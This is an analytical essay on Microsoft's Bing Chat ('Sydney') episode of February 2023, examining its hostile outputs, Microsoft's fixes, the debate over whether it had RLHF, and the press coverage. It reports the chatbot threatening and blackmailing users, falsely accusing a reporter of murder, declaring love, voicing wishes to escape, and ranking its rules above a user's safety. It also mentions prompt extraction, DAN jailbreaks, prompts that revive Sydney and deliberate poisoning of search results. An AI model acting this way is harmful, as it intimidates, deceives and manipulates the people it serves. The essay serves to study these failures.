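Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, had the best-known conversation that same week. It lasted two hours, and he deliberately pushed the chatbot, for example by asking about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the parts of a personality that people hide. The chatbot told him that its name was Sydney and that it wanted to escape the confines of a search engine. It also said that it loved him and that he was "not happily married". His questions about a hidden self invited dark answers, but they hardly explain the declaration of love. The newspaper put the story on its front page.

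The table sets out these exchanges and several others. All the dates are from February 2023 except the first.

| Date and user | How far the user pushed | What the chatbot wrote | How well confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 November 2022, Deepa Gupta | Slightly: compared it to a robot, then threatened to report it | Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed" | Forum post only. Microsoft confirmed the Indian tests but not these replies |
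| 12 February, Curious_Evolver | Wanted a film, then kept correcting the date | The year was 2022, and the user had "not been a good user" | Screenshots on Reddit |
| By 15 February, yaosio | By accident, according to the user, who mentioned its lack of memory | It felt "sad and scared" | Screenshots on Reddit |
| 14 February, Marvin von Hagen | Hard: had published its instructions, then asked if its rules outranked his safety | Its rules came before not harming him | Von Hagen's own record, which Time magazine reported |
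| 15 February, Nathan Edwards, an editor at The Verge | Unclear | It had spied on a Microsoft developer, fallen in love with the developer and committed murder | Edwards's own account |
| Mid-February, Seth Lazar, a philosopher | Unclear from the published quotation | "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you" | Lazar's own account, which Time reported |
| Reported 16 February, Kevin Roose | Hard: two hours of probing questions | It was Sydney, wanted to be free and loved him | Published transcript. A senior Microsoft executive discussed it with him |
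| Reported 17 February, an Associated Press reporter | A journalist whose agency had already reported its errors | Insults, and an accusation that the reporter had committed a murder in the 1990s | The agency's own report |

The best-documented conversations are mostly the ones in which the user pushed hardest. Journalists keep transcripts and have editors, but they also try to provoke bad behavior. The *Avatar* dispute is much better evidence about ordinary use, since the user only wanted to see a film, but the evidence for it is a stranger's screenshots. The argument that the chatbot's politeness could easily break down for any user depends on weaker documents like these being authentic.

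The screenshots are probably genuine. Willison said the *Avatar* exchange looked like a prank, but he thought it fitted the other examples too well to be one, and the user's comment history looked like that of an ordinary Reddit member. He also trusted Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery and had seen the same patterns himself. Journalists at the technology news site Ars Technica independently confirmed the behaviour after a Reddit user described a hostile exchange about one of the site's articles. This doesn't prove that any particular screenshot is real, but a few fakes would not change the general picture much.

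Microsoft never went through the conversations one by one. Jordi Ribas, its vice-president for search and AI, conceded on 21 February that very long chats could produce answers "in a tone that we did not intend". Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, had told Roose that theirs was "exactly the sort of conversation we need to be having", and that such things were "impossible to discover in the lab".

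Scott had a point that a company's own testers will not try everything the public tries, but Microsoft had already tested Sydney outside the lab, in India, and at least one member of the public had reported this behaviour to the company. Louise Matsakis argued in Semafor that executives can be forgiven for not reading a few forum posts, but should have known that chatbots tend to misbehave when users provoke them. Microsoft had withdrawn another chatbot, Tay, in 2016 after it began posting racist messages on Twitter within a day of its launch.

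The chatbot threatened Lazar, a philosopher and critic of Microsoft, with blackmail. He later argued, together with Narayanan and Kapoor, that alignment training had largely solved the problem of toxic answers to unsuspecting users. His experience with Bing does not refute that argument, which was about what such training could do when a company applied it properly. But it does show that a very large company could release a product to the public without having solved the problem.

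### Five turns and no feelings

On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each session to five turns, each consisting of one user message and one reply. It also rewrote the hidden instructions so that Sydney had to stop when it disagreed with a user and refuse to discuss "life, existence or sentience". When a user asked about its feelings or about Sydney, the chatbot now replied with some version of "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation" and asked for patience because it was still learning.

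In the excerpts that Willison published from the *Avatar* dispute, the chatbot was already insisting, politely, that the year was 2022 by the user's fifth message, and it did not complain of wasted time until at least the eighth. Under the new cap, a fresh session would have started before the chatbot turned hostile, but the user would still have been told the wrong year. This is roughly what critics of polite chatbots feared, that developers would remove the hostility without fixing the errors.

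Microsoft was trying to stop a chatbot from abusing its customers, and the cap on conversation length was a sensible thing to do in a hurry. It would have made Roose's two-hour conversation impossible, but it would not have prevented the threat to von Hagen, which, as Willison reproduced it, came in reply to a single message.

Christiano had predicted a month earlier that companies would settle for superficial corrections, and the cap was a very crude one. It shortened the time anyone could spend with the model but did not change the model itself.

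Microsoft did not slow the rollout after imposing the limits. Five days later, on 22 February, it was putting the chatbot on smartphones, the Associated Press (2023) reported in *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes*.

Many users were furious about the limits. A common complaint was that the product had become "useless". Some said that Microsoft had "lobotomized" Sydney, and a few argued that it had been sentient. These users had seen more of the chatbot's bad behaviour than almost anyone, and they wanted the old Sydney back, either because they found it entertaining or because they had grown attached to it. They thought Microsoft had too much control over it.

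Some users could still bring out the Sydney persona with specially written prompts, and Cristiano Giardina built a website called "Bring Sydney Back" that let visitors talk to a version of it. Microsoft's limits therefore protected people who used the chatbot as intended but did not stop those willing to make some effort to find Sydney. ChatGPT's refusals had a similar weakness, which users had exploited with DAN prompts over the winter.

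Microsoft then raised the cap in stages, eventually to 30 turns per session, which was more than the whole *Avatar* argument had taken. By then the company was presumably relying on something other than short conversations to keep the chatbot civil.

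## Why Bing Chat was hostile: the evidence on its training

Critics of polite chatbots mostly blame feedback training, which they think makes a model polite without changing much else about it. Sydney's outbursts would be strong evidence for this view only if Bing Chat had gone through feedback training before its release. If Microsoft skipped that step, the outbursts show how a model behaves without feedback training and reveal little about how reliably the training works.

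OpenAI explained at launch how it had trained ChatGPT, so the DAN jailbreaks are clearly failures of a model trained with feedback. Microsoft was much vaguer about Bing Chat, so outsiders have had to piece together its training from a launch talk, an executive's tweets and a few press reports, some of which conflict.

### An early GPT-4, trained in a hurry

In mid-February 2023 Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, proposed that Bing Chat was a GPT-4 model that Microsoft had fine-tuned on sample dialogues in a rush to beat Google, with little or no RLHF. He posted this explanation as a comment under *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a forum post by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, and many people on the AI forums came to accept it. Willison wrote in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT* that the idea matched some of his own suspicions.

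Branwen had several reasons. Microsoft had called its model more powerful than ChatGPT, and Nadella had pointedly declined to say whether it was GPT-4. The chatbot also had habits that he associated with base models. It would start repeating itself, which human raters hate and feedback training therefore tends to remove. It would also attempt poems that didn't rhyme, which ChatGPT generally refused to do.

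He also doubted that Microsoft had the time or the means to do RLHF. Bing Chat came out only ten weeks after ChatGPT, and OpenAI had spent more than six years on learning from human preferences. He saw no reason for OpenAI to hand over the ratings it had paid for. He thought an engineer with a two-month deadline would choose supervised fine-tuning, which is much simpler.

The argument that Microsoft lacked time is weaker than it looks. Branwen conceded in a footnote that Nadella had seen the model in the summer of 2022, which would have given Microsoft about six months. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Microsoft was already working OpenAI's technology into Bing when OpenAI told it about ChatGPT a few weeks before the release.

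His theory does help explain the *Avatar* quarrel, in which the chatbot first gave the correct date and then concluded that it was 2022. Microsoft executives blamed the lingering code name on training done during development. Branwen suggested that the company had fine-tuned the model on dialogues that began with old instructions, which included the name Sydney and a date in 2022. If so, training may have fixed one year in the model's parameters while the conversation supplied another.

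Branwen attributed the drift in long conversations to a known weakness of learning by imitation. A self-driving car trained only on recordings of careful drivers has examples only of driving in the middle of the lane. If it strays towards the kerb, it has no example to copy, and its next mistake takes it further out. A chatbot has the same problem because its own replies become part of the text it continues. One sulky reply makes the conversation look slightly more like a quarrel, and the base model learned from the web how quarrels continue. Feedback training counters this because the model practises on its own answers and raters mark down the bad ones. Branwen observed that ChatGPT returned to its usual manner after an odd reply, whereas Sydney became steadily stranger.

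Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Let *a* be the chance that a polite chatbot turns hostile in any one reply, and *b* the chance that a hostile one recovers. If it starts out polite, then after *n* replies

chance that it is hostile = a / (a + b) × (1 − (1 − a − b)^n)

Suppose two chatbots, when calm, each have a 2% chance of turning hostile in the next reply (*a*). Once hostile, the one that learned only by imitation has a 5% chance of calming down in the next reply (*b*), while the one that also had feedback training has a 60% chance. After five replies, the chance of hostility is about 9% for the imitation-only chatbot and 3% for the other. After thirty, it is 25% and still 3%. The gap comes entirely from how quickly each one calms down. Microsoft's five-turn cap would hide most of that gap without improving the model.

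### Size, persona, instructions and search

Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, had a worse worry, that Bing Chat might have had reasonable safety training on top of a larger base model, and that failures of this kind might be harder to train out of larger models. He pointed to Anthropic research in which larger models, and those with more RLHF, more often expressed a wish for power or self-preservation. A forum member who had studied the paper cautioned that it showed this only for models playing an "Assistant" character. Branwen replied that Sydney was supposed to be an assistant, so the finding applied. On Hubinger's hypothesis, a long conversation turns hostile because it gives the user more chances to threaten the character, by correcting it or asking about its rules, and a larger model is better at staying in character and defending itself.

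The best evidence against Hubinger's view is GPT-4. OpenAI released the finished model five weeks after Bing Chat's launch, and it did not become hostile when users asked routine questions, such as when a film was showing. So more training could remove the behaviour in a model of that size. Hubinger could still be right about much larger models.

Bing Chat may have been hostile simply because Microsoft chose a bad persona. The hidden instructions called for "entertaining and engaging" answers, and the sample dialogues seem to have made Sydney prone to emoji and emotional appeals. A language model playing a character writes what that character would plausibly write, and a chatty character with a name and feelings can plausibly sulk or declare love for a user. Each reply also adds to the character, so by the second hour with Roose the model was continuing a story about a lovesick chatbot, most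 of which it had written itself.

The Indian complaint of November 2022 gives the persona explanation some support. Parakhin said that the earliest Sydney ran on Turing-Megatron, an older language model unrelated to OpenAI, and that Microsoft moved to OpenAI's model by "gradual iterations". Microsoft admitted in 2024 that it had mixed some GPT-4 answers into a small Indian trial, so it is unclear which model produced the insults to Deepa Gupta. If it was an older one, then Sydney was rude before it used GPT-4. The likeliest common factor would then be the persona or the dialogues used to teach it, and there would be little need for Hubinger's hypothesis.

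The hidden instructions may have prompted accusations as well as setting the tone. They told the chatbot that its rules were "confidential and permanent" and that it must not disclose them. With that text at the top of every conversation, the longer a user persists, the more they resemble someone trying to manipulate the chatbot, and the likely continuation is a refusal followed by an accusation. This explanation fits the threat to von Hagen, who had extracted the rules, but it fits the *Avatar* quarrel poorly because nobody there had asked about them.

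The leaked text was also incomplete. Microsoft had confirmed it as genuine, but Parakhin wrote that the real instructions would contain some sample exchanges, and the leaked ones had none. One forum member then got the chatbot to produce what looked like one of these, a conversation with "Human A". The same person noticed that the text changed when Microsoft updated Bing, which suggests that the chatbot was reading instructions rather than repeating text memorised in training. But outsiders cannot say whether an unseen example taught it to argue.

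Bing Chat could also read about itself, because when a user asked about Sydney, it searched the web and used the results to write its answer. From the middle of February those results described a hostile, lovelorn chatbot, which made further hostile answers more likely, and users then posted those answers online. Branwen found that the chatbot was retrieving his own comments, and warned anyone testing it that "writing about 'Sydney' changes Sydney". Some users deliberately tried to fill the search results with text that would steer it. Microsoft's cap on session length cleared the conversation but left these web pages available for the chatbot to retrieve.

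This loop probably made some of the later conversations worse. It cannot have started the hostility, since Gupta's exchange came before anyone had written about Sydney, and the *Avatar* user was asking about a film.

Microsoft attributed the hostility to long sessions, which it said confused the model. Parakhin described a fault in how the system labelled messages, which made the model lose track of "who said what". In that state, he wrote, it was "just continuing the pattern", and if someone was arguing it would most likely go on arguing. He told users that starting a new session would fix the problem. He added that people had found they could trigger the fault by writing very rude or strange things for several turns, after which the model began predicting the user's next message instead of replying.

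The *Avatar* transcript fits part of this quite well. The user kept telling the chatbot that it was wrong about the year, and the chatbot finally demanded that the user admit to being wrong. But the user was not being rude or strange, and the threat to von Hagen came in reply to a single message. Parakhin's explanation is also close to Branwen's, because a model that continues an argument whenever the labels fail is behaving like a base model. Parakhin's explanation leaves open whether feedback training would have stopped this.

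### What Microsoft's staff disclosed

Sarah Bird, who led responsible-AI engineering at Microsoft, gave the fullest description of the safety work at the launch. She said Microsoft was working with OpenAI to "improve the model behavior through fine-tuning". Her team had also had the new model play a hostile user and hold thousands of conversations with Bing. Bird gave the example of a user asking for help planning an attack on a school. To grade the conversations, the team adapted the guidelines that expert linguists use for labelling data, and refined them until the model's labels largely agreed with the experts'.

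Branwen thought the talk nearly settled that Bing Chat had not been trained with RLHF, because Bird went into detail but mentioned only fine-tuning, testing and classification, never RLHF or rewards. He took the thousands of harmful conversations as a further sign, since breaking ChatGPT had taken human ingenuity, while a machine seemed to be breaking Bing many times over.

Branwen read too much into Bird's remarks. Bird said that the simulated user held *potentially* harmful conversations to find out how Bing would react, so the thousands of conversations were attempts, not successes. People in the industry also use "fine-tuning" loosely for any training after the base model, including RLHF, and a speaker at a product launch has little reason to name the algorithm. If OpenAI was helping to fine-tune the model, Microsoft was less cut off from OpenAI's methods than Branwen supposed.

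Even if OpenAI had supplied a model already trained with RLHF, Branwen would have expected Microsoft's later supervised fine-tuning to undo most of that training, because imitation pulls the model back towards predicting text. He said he knew of no case where anyone had tried this.

The talk is better evidence about why Microsoft missed the problem. Bird's team was looking for cases where the chatbot gave dangerous help, and a classifier built to catch attack plans will not flag a chatbot that nags, repeats itself and overuses emoji. She acknowledged that long conversations were hard for most AI to classify. Parakhin said that his team had concentrated on accuracy, security and the standard responsible-AI issues, and that most people used the chatbot for only one to three turns. He also said that when the team set Bing to attack itself, it was less creative than real users and "very nice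 by default".

Parakhin made his most discussed remark about training on 1 March 2023, when Microsoft was introducing a switch between creative, balanced and precise modes. Asked what the switch changed, he said there were multiple changes, "including differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Branwen inferred that RLHF was new to the product and that Microsoft had probably not used it before. The remark is equally consistent with a February model that had some RLHF and March models that had different amounts. It establishes only that at least one of Bing's models had RLHF three weeks after the launch.

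Two weeks later Microsoft confirmed that Bing Chat had been running on an early version of GPT-4. Branwen had originally guessed the model correctly, though he had wavered after an anonymous source told him it was not GPT-4. He then added a note to his comment saying that Sydney's being a GPT-4 without RLHF "has now been confirmed", but Microsoft had confirmed only which model it was, not that it lacked RLHF.

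He then revised the theory. Bing Chat had not seemed much smarter than ChatGPT, and OpenAI was charging so much for GPT-4 that he wondered how Microsoft could afford to run it in long free conversations. He concluded that OpenAI had given Microsoft a snapshot from partway through GPT-4's training, before developers would normally apply RLHF. This is plausible, but no one at either company has publicly endorsed it.

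### OpenAI's warning and the New Yorker's account

The strongest evidence for Branwen's view is the Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to go slowly, because it does not rely on inferring what a speech implied. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI had pointed out the risk of releasing a chatbot built on an unreleased version of GPT-4 that "hadn't been given more training".

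Branwen called this further proof that Microsoft had skipped RLHF. It does show that OpenAI thought the training was incomplete and that its staff expected inaccurate and strange answers. But someone would ask for "more training" if the model had received some feedback training and needed a lot more.

OpenAI's staff also described how GPT-4 behaved before the final stage of its training. Dave Willner, the head of trust and safety, told the Atlantic in 2023 that the model tended to be "a bit of a mirror", so it might encourage self-harm in a user who was considering it. Murati said that asking it how to get someone to go out with you could produce "crazy, manipulative things". Training on ratings from hundreds of human testers then removed some of this behavior. An early GPT-4 without those ratings would therefore have shared much of Sydney's behavior, and a model that mirrors its user would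 get worse the longer an argument lasted.

Charles Duhigg's December 2023 article in the New Yorker, based largely on interviews at Microsoft, is evidence to the contrary. Duhigg wrote that the company's responsible-AI group was among the first at Microsoft to get GPT-4. When a tester there asked it to play a sexual predator grooming a child, it did so alarmingly well, and Bird ordered new safeguards. Duhigg names RLHF as one of them. He wrote that hundreds of workers put questions to Microsoft's version of the model and chose the better of two answers. From these choices the model learned, for example, to be cautious when someone asked about twelve-year-olds and condoms.

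Branwen admitted that he did not know how to reconcile Duhigg's account with his theory. Duhigg could not have confused RLHF with the self-testing Bird described at the launch, because Duhigg described the self-testing separately. Branwen suggested that Duhigg's sources had mixed up the order of events, and that the RLHF came after February, when a tamer model replaced Sydney. He also allowed that Microsoft might have done RLHF so badly that nobody could tell it had been done.

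He preferred the explanation about timing because Scott and Bird had a habit of releasing things first and fixing them later. Duhigg had reported that they once released an image generator to find out whether a suspected problem would bother anyone, and Scott told him, "You have to experiment in public." That fairly describes how Microsoft handled Sydney, but a story about an image generator is weak evidence of when hundreds of raters started working on a chatbot. Duhigg's passage gives no dates, so Branwen's guess remains possible.

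The two accounts can be reconciled more simply. Microsoft could have done RLHF before the launch, done it competently for the harms it had in mind, and still have released Sydney. The workers Duhigg describes judged answers to questions, some of them borderline cases involving sex or violence. He doesn't mention them judging long exchanges, such as the twentieth message of an argument about what year it is. Casper and colleagues, as noted earlier, expected feedback training to work less well on long conversations because they are expensive to rate. This possibility should interest the critics, because Bing Chat would then be a case of real feedback training that failed on conversations its raters had never seen.

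Later disclosures have not settled the dispute over RLHF. Microsoft's 2024 correction, the New Yorker's 2026 investigation of Altman, and Campbell's 2026 testimony in the Musk trial concern the Indian tests and the safety review that Microsoft bypassed.

### Sydney as a natural experiment

If Branwen is right, comparing Bing Chat with ChatGPT gives useful evidence about the effects of RLHF, because ChatGPT was trained with RLHF and Bing Chat with the closest substitute. The comparison would be what economists call a natural experiment, in which events happen to separate two groups that differ in one respect, such as neighbouring towns with different minimum wages. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made this argument in the comments on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

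Habryka and Christiano had already been arguing about how much RLHF mattered to ChatGPT's success. Habryka thought it was nearly the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano thought OpenAI could have had a very similar effect by supervised training on good dialogues. In his view, it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with ordinary users, made it easy to try, and surprised people who hadn't noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3. He cited comparisons between OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which had shown "real but modest effects" from RLHF. Another commenter explained that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Both had therefore learned from human ratings, so the comparison could only show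 what the reinforcement learning added.

When Sydney appeared, Habryka returned to the thread and wrote that Bing Chat seemed to have been trained for a few months with the best technology short of RLHF, and that the result was "economically unviable". He predicted that Microsoft would have to fix it with RLHF because more supervised training would not be enough. Another participant added that benchmarks of ordinary tasks are of little use for predicting what happens when hostile users try a product. Habryka agreed, and noted that users of 4chan, a forum known for trolling, had been playing with ChatGPT for some time with much less disastrous results.

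His prediction held up fairly well. Parakhin mentioned RLHF within weeks, and Microsoft later raised the session limit to 30 turns without another episode like Sydney. This is some of the better evidence for Branwen's theory, since a fix that works quickly suggests that something obvious had been missing. But Microsoft was changing the hidden instructions, the session limits and the models at the same time, so the improvement can't all be attributed to RLHF.

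Comparing Bing Chat with ChatGPT is a poor experiment because they differed in their base models, personas and hidden instructions, and only Bing Chat had live search. Any of these differences might have caused some of the hostility. Habryka made his argument conditional on Branwen's story being correct, but others dropped the condition. In a later forum thread on whether alignment work had ever prevented anything bad, a commenter wrote that the "entire reason" for Sydney's misbehaviour was the lack of RLHF, called the episode a success story for the method, and linked to Branwen's comment as the source.

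Christiano later added a note to the post, partly in response to Habryka, in which he remarked that people overrate what RLHF does, but he did not concede.

### How much the outbursts can prove

An example with invented numbers helps show why the training history matters so much. Suppose someone starts with a 0.5 probability that the politeness produced by feedback training is brittle. With that training, Bing Chat had a 0.4 chance of public outbursts like Sydney's if such politeness is brittle and a 0.05 chance if it is not. Without that training, the chance was 0.6 either way, because the model's politeness came from somewhere else.

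Suppose first that Bing Chat certainly had feedback training. Bayes' rule gives the new belief as

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.89

Now suppose the chance that Bing Chat had the training was only 0.1. The chance of outbursts is then 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.58 if the politeness is brittle and 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.545 if it is sturdy. Because these are almost the same, the outbursts raise the belief that the politeness is brittle only from 0.5 to 0.52.

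| Chance that Bing Chat had feedback training, judged without the outbursts | Belief that trained politeness is brittle, after the outbursts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 |
| 0 | 0.50 |

The chance in the left-hand column has to come from other evidence, such as the newspaper reports and the launch talk, because the formula already accounts for the outbursts. On the same numbers, the outbursts lower a 50% chance that Bing Chat had the training to about 27%. Branwen reasoned partly from the outbursts, which is reasonable, but anyone who enters his conclusion in the left-hand column counts them twice.

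Apart from Bing Chat's behaviour, the Journal's report makes it likely that its training was incomplete, while Duhigg's makes it hard to be sure that it had no RLHF at all. A probability of about 0.3 that it had feedback training comparable to ChatGPT's seems reasonable, and that gives a belief of 0.55. Someone who trusts Duhigg's sources more than Branwen did might reach 0.6. Both are small changes from 0.5, considering how memorable the transcripts are.

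The calculation treats feedback training as something a model either has or lacks, though the likeliest explanation may be that Bing Chat had a little. It also concerns RLHF alone. Sydney more strongly supports critics who distrust assistant training in general, since by Bird's account Microsoft did fine-tune and test the model for good conduct, and it still became hostile within a week of the launch. But that fine-tuning is a fair stand-in for RLHF only if Christiano was right that imitation works nearly as well. If Habryka was right, Microsoft released a chatbot without the most effective part of the training.

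## February to May 2023: how news coverage explained the failures

In February 2023 reporters had to explain Bing Chat's behaviour without knowing its cause. They offered four main explanations, often several in one article: the machine was eerie and perhaps sentient, the product was faulty, Microsoft had rushed the release, or nobody knew how to control such systems. A reader could accept any of the first three and still believe that a more careful company would have its chatbot under control.

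The stories reached a lot of people. Willison (2023) reported in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* that the page where he had collected the chatbot's strangest replies drew over a million unique visitors and led to his first appearance on live television news. Roose described his conversation with the chatbot on a daily New York Times podcast, in the episode *The Online Search Wars Got Scary. Fast*.

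### An eerie machine

Roose (2023) wrote the column that most people remember, *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*. A week earlier he had told his readers that the new Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine. After two hours with it on the night of Valentine's Day, he thought it was "not ready for human contact" and had trouble sleeping. He no longer thought that the biggest problem with these models was factual errors. He now feared that the models would learn to influence people and persuade some to do harm.

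The Times gave the column unusual prominence, running it on the print front page and, on the morning it came out, near the top of its website. A LessWrong user wrote that day, in a post titled *NYT*, that the column was as high on the site as a story could be without being about politics, and that it had slipped to fifth by the afternoon.

Roose qualified his account, admitting that he had pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone and that he expected most people to use it for homework and shopping. He wrote, "I know that Sydney is not sentient". He guessed that the model might have drawn on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human, or that his questions about dark fantasies had made unhinged answers more likely. He also wrote that people may never know exactly why these models respond as they do. That comes close to the explanation that nobody controls them, but he gave it only one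 sentence.

Headlines repeated the chatbot's eerie statements without the qualifications. The Times published the transcript under the words "I Want to Be Alive", and Fortune used the same words over a story by Pringle (2023), *‘I want to be alive’*. One of the headlines that Google News grouped together, over a story by Joe Silverstein, described the chatbot as wanting to "steal nuclear codes" and create a "deadly virus". In Roose's column, the chatbot expressed those wishes when asked what it would do if it could take any action, however extreme, to satisfy its shadow self.

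Other commentators were openly awed. The introduction to The Ringer's podcast *Bing Chatbot Gone Wild* (2023), which had Roose as its guest, compared the moment to the discovery of an alien intelligence. But none of the reporters who had these conversations claimed that the chatbot was conscious. The Washington Post's news story, which the Connecticut newspaper The Day reprinted as *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, mentioned that some people had concluded it was sentient, then quoted Marcus calling it "autocomplete on steroids".

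### A faulty product from a company in a hurry

The Associated Press treated the hostility as a defect, although its reporter Matt O'Brien had received some of the worst of it. His story ran in local outlets under titles such as NBC DFW's *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*. O'Brien explained that Microsoft had rushed to get ahead of Google and had expected factual errors but not belligerence. In one version of the headline, Microsoft was looking to "tame" the chatbot. A few days later, O'Brien (2023) reported the follow-up in *Microsoft to launch Bing chatbot on smartphones after curbing its wayward A.I*. The language suggests an unruly animal being brought back under control.

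O'Brien quoted Arvind Narayanan, who thought OpenAI had done a decent job of filtering ChatGPT's toxic answers and found it "utterly bizarre that Microsoft decided to remove those guardrails". Narayanan was assuming that Bing Chat had once had them. Ribas had told the agency that Bing ran on GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT, but it ran on an early GPT-4, which may never have had training comparable to ChatGPT's. Readers in February were therefore told that a working safeguard existed and that Microsoft had removed it. If anything, this made ChatGPT look better controlled than before, in the month when DAN was most popular.

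NPR's account was similar. Its host introduced the radio story by saying the chatbot had "gone rogue". In *How Microsoft's experiment in artificial intelligence tech backfired*, Allyn then asked Narayanan why, and Narayanan pointed to training text from Reddit, 4chan and other "dark corners of the internet". That reasonably explains where the rudeness came from, but not why Bing was so much ruder than ChatGPT, which had also learned from the web.

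NPR's written version, which the Los Angeles public radio station LAist carried as *Microsoft's New AI Chatbot Has Been Saying Some 'Crazy And Unhinged Things'*, made a worse mistake. It described reinforcement learning as a process in which a chatbot's answers become more refined the more people use it. Use alone doesn't refine the answers, because developers have to retrain the model. Readers who believed NPR would expect Bing Chat to improve simply by talking to more people, an idea Microsoft's Caitlin Roulston had encouraged when she told the Post that users' feedback was "allowing the model to learn".

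Several critics accused the companies of haste. In the Post's news story, Narayanan called the chatbot's quick release irresponsible, and Marcus complained that the companies were using the public as experimental subjects. In the Bloomberg opinion column *Worse than wrong, Microsoft's 'Sydney' is too convincing*, Olson accused Microsoft of "too much too soon". Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*, had the strongest evidence of carelessness, the complaint from India that predated the launch.

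Microsoft said such failures were to be expected. Yusuf Mehdi, a corporate vice president, told NPR that there had been "literally a handful of examples" among up to a million testers and that the company did not regret the release.

Readers could also have got the impression that the problem was mainly political bias. *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023) described how Microsoft and OpenAI were trying to reassure the public. That week, OpenAI had published a post on how its human reviewers shape ChatGPT, which addressed complaints that the chatbot took political sides. Mollman's example was that ChatGPT would write a poem admiring Joe Biden but not Donald Trump. The article put this alongside Sydney's declaration of love to a married columnist, which the guidelines OpenAI had shared did little to explain.

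### A system its makers cannot control

TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* gave the fullest version of the fourth explanation. The magazine said even the scientists who build these models know "startlingly little about how they work". It compared feedback training to teaching a dog tricks with treats and scolding, then quoted Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, on why he thought it inadequate. Leahy said the training put "a nice little mask" with a smiley face on an alien system, and that the mask stayed on only "if you don't push it too far". He called Sydney a "warning shot" and expected systems of its type to become "existentially dangerous".

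This presents the shoggoth picture to a magazine's mass readership and includes most of the illusion-of-control claim. In the same article, Marvin von Hagen, the student whom the chatbot had threatened, said that people who warned about AI used to seem as if they had read too much science fiction, but "now it's part of a consumer product, more people are noticing".

Leahy's account has two weak points. The mask stands for feedback training, which Bing Chat may have lacked. And the user who asked about *Avatar* barely pushed, so that conversation went worse than his account would suggest. The account fits DAN better, which he also discussed, because ChatGPT had certainly had feedback training. He argued that neither company had intended what happened, and that no one had programmed the behaviour in, as they would have with ordinary software. "We cannot bound what these systems do at all,"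 he said.

Similar thoughts appeared less prominently elsewhere. The Post ended its story with Marcus's remark that these models are black boxes and that no one knows exactly how to put sufficient guardrails on them. The same story quoted Dario Amodei, a founder of the AI company Anthropic, saying at a conference that a developer has to release a model to a million people "before you discover some of the things that it can do". Amodei was worried about hidden abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, rather than rudeness.

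Tangermann's article in the technology magazine Futurism, *Microsoft's Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It*, used the language of lost control most freely. He wrote that the chatbot was starting to "spin out of control" and was more of a "loose cannon" than Microsoft was letting on. That could mean that nobody can control these models, or only that Microsoft had lost control of one of them. A hurried reader would probably have taken the second meaning.

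### DAN as mischief

In the same fortnight, the press covered DAN as something people did to ChatGPT. CNBC described a jailbreak meant to make it break its own rules, Vice wrote about people who were jailbreaking it, and Insider interviewed the hobbyists responsible. The Bing Chat stories focused instead on the chatbot's own actions, saying that it made threats, declared its love and went rogue.

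In an article about Bing's tirade against a journalist, Futurism explained why Bing seemed worse. Experts had long warned that people could use ChatGPT to produce misinformation, but Bing was producing lies about a real person without being asked.

That distinction is fair and matches the difference between adversarial and ordinary use. But it made DAN easy to dismiss, although DAN was at least as good evidence about control as Microsoft's hurried launch. Tom's Guide was unusual in treating DAN as the more serious of the two, and TIME in presenting both as symptoms of one problem.

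Reporters sometimes presented the Bing story as user mischief too. The Post warned that users who posted hostile screenshots might have been trying to provoke the chatbot, and quoted Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech: "It's human nature to try to break these things". Its reporters could not verify the *Avatar* exchange and called it "alleged". The caution was proper, but it gave the Post's readers reason to doubt the best example of hostility in ordinary use.

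### What the content analyses counted

Two studies counted coverage from these months. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, collected 671 British news headlines from 1 January to 30 May 2023 that contained a term such as "AI", "ChatGPT" or "Bard". They read the headlines for shared patterns and settled on six themes.

| Theme | Headlines | Share | Typical subjects |
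|---|---|---|---|
| Impending danger | 248 | 37% | Jobs at risk, Elon Musk on "annihilation", Altman's warning to US senators |
| Explanation | 173 | 26% | New products and features, including Microsoft's plans for Bing |
| Positive capabilities | 89 | 13% | A four-day week, medical advice |
| Negative capabilities | 77 | 11% | Wrong answers, a false claim that a mayor had been to prison |
| Experiment | 28 | 4% | A journalist tries out a chatbot |
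| Humour | 24 | 4% | Jokes and love poems |
| Unclassified | 32 | 5% | Headlines too vague to place |

The largest theme, with 37% of headlines, covers both job losses and human extinction, so it is unclear how many headlines were about losing control of AI. A story about Bing's threats could have been classified under danger, negative capabilities or experiment, and some would have been left out because "Bing" was not a search term. Roe and Perkins broke the themes down by newspaper, not by month, so the effect of February's events is also unclear. They found 38 headlines in January, 133 in February, 127 in March, 178 in April and 195 in May. The February increase coincided with the launch of the new Bing and Google's announcement of Bard, and the monthly total was still rising in May, long after the Sydney episode had ended.

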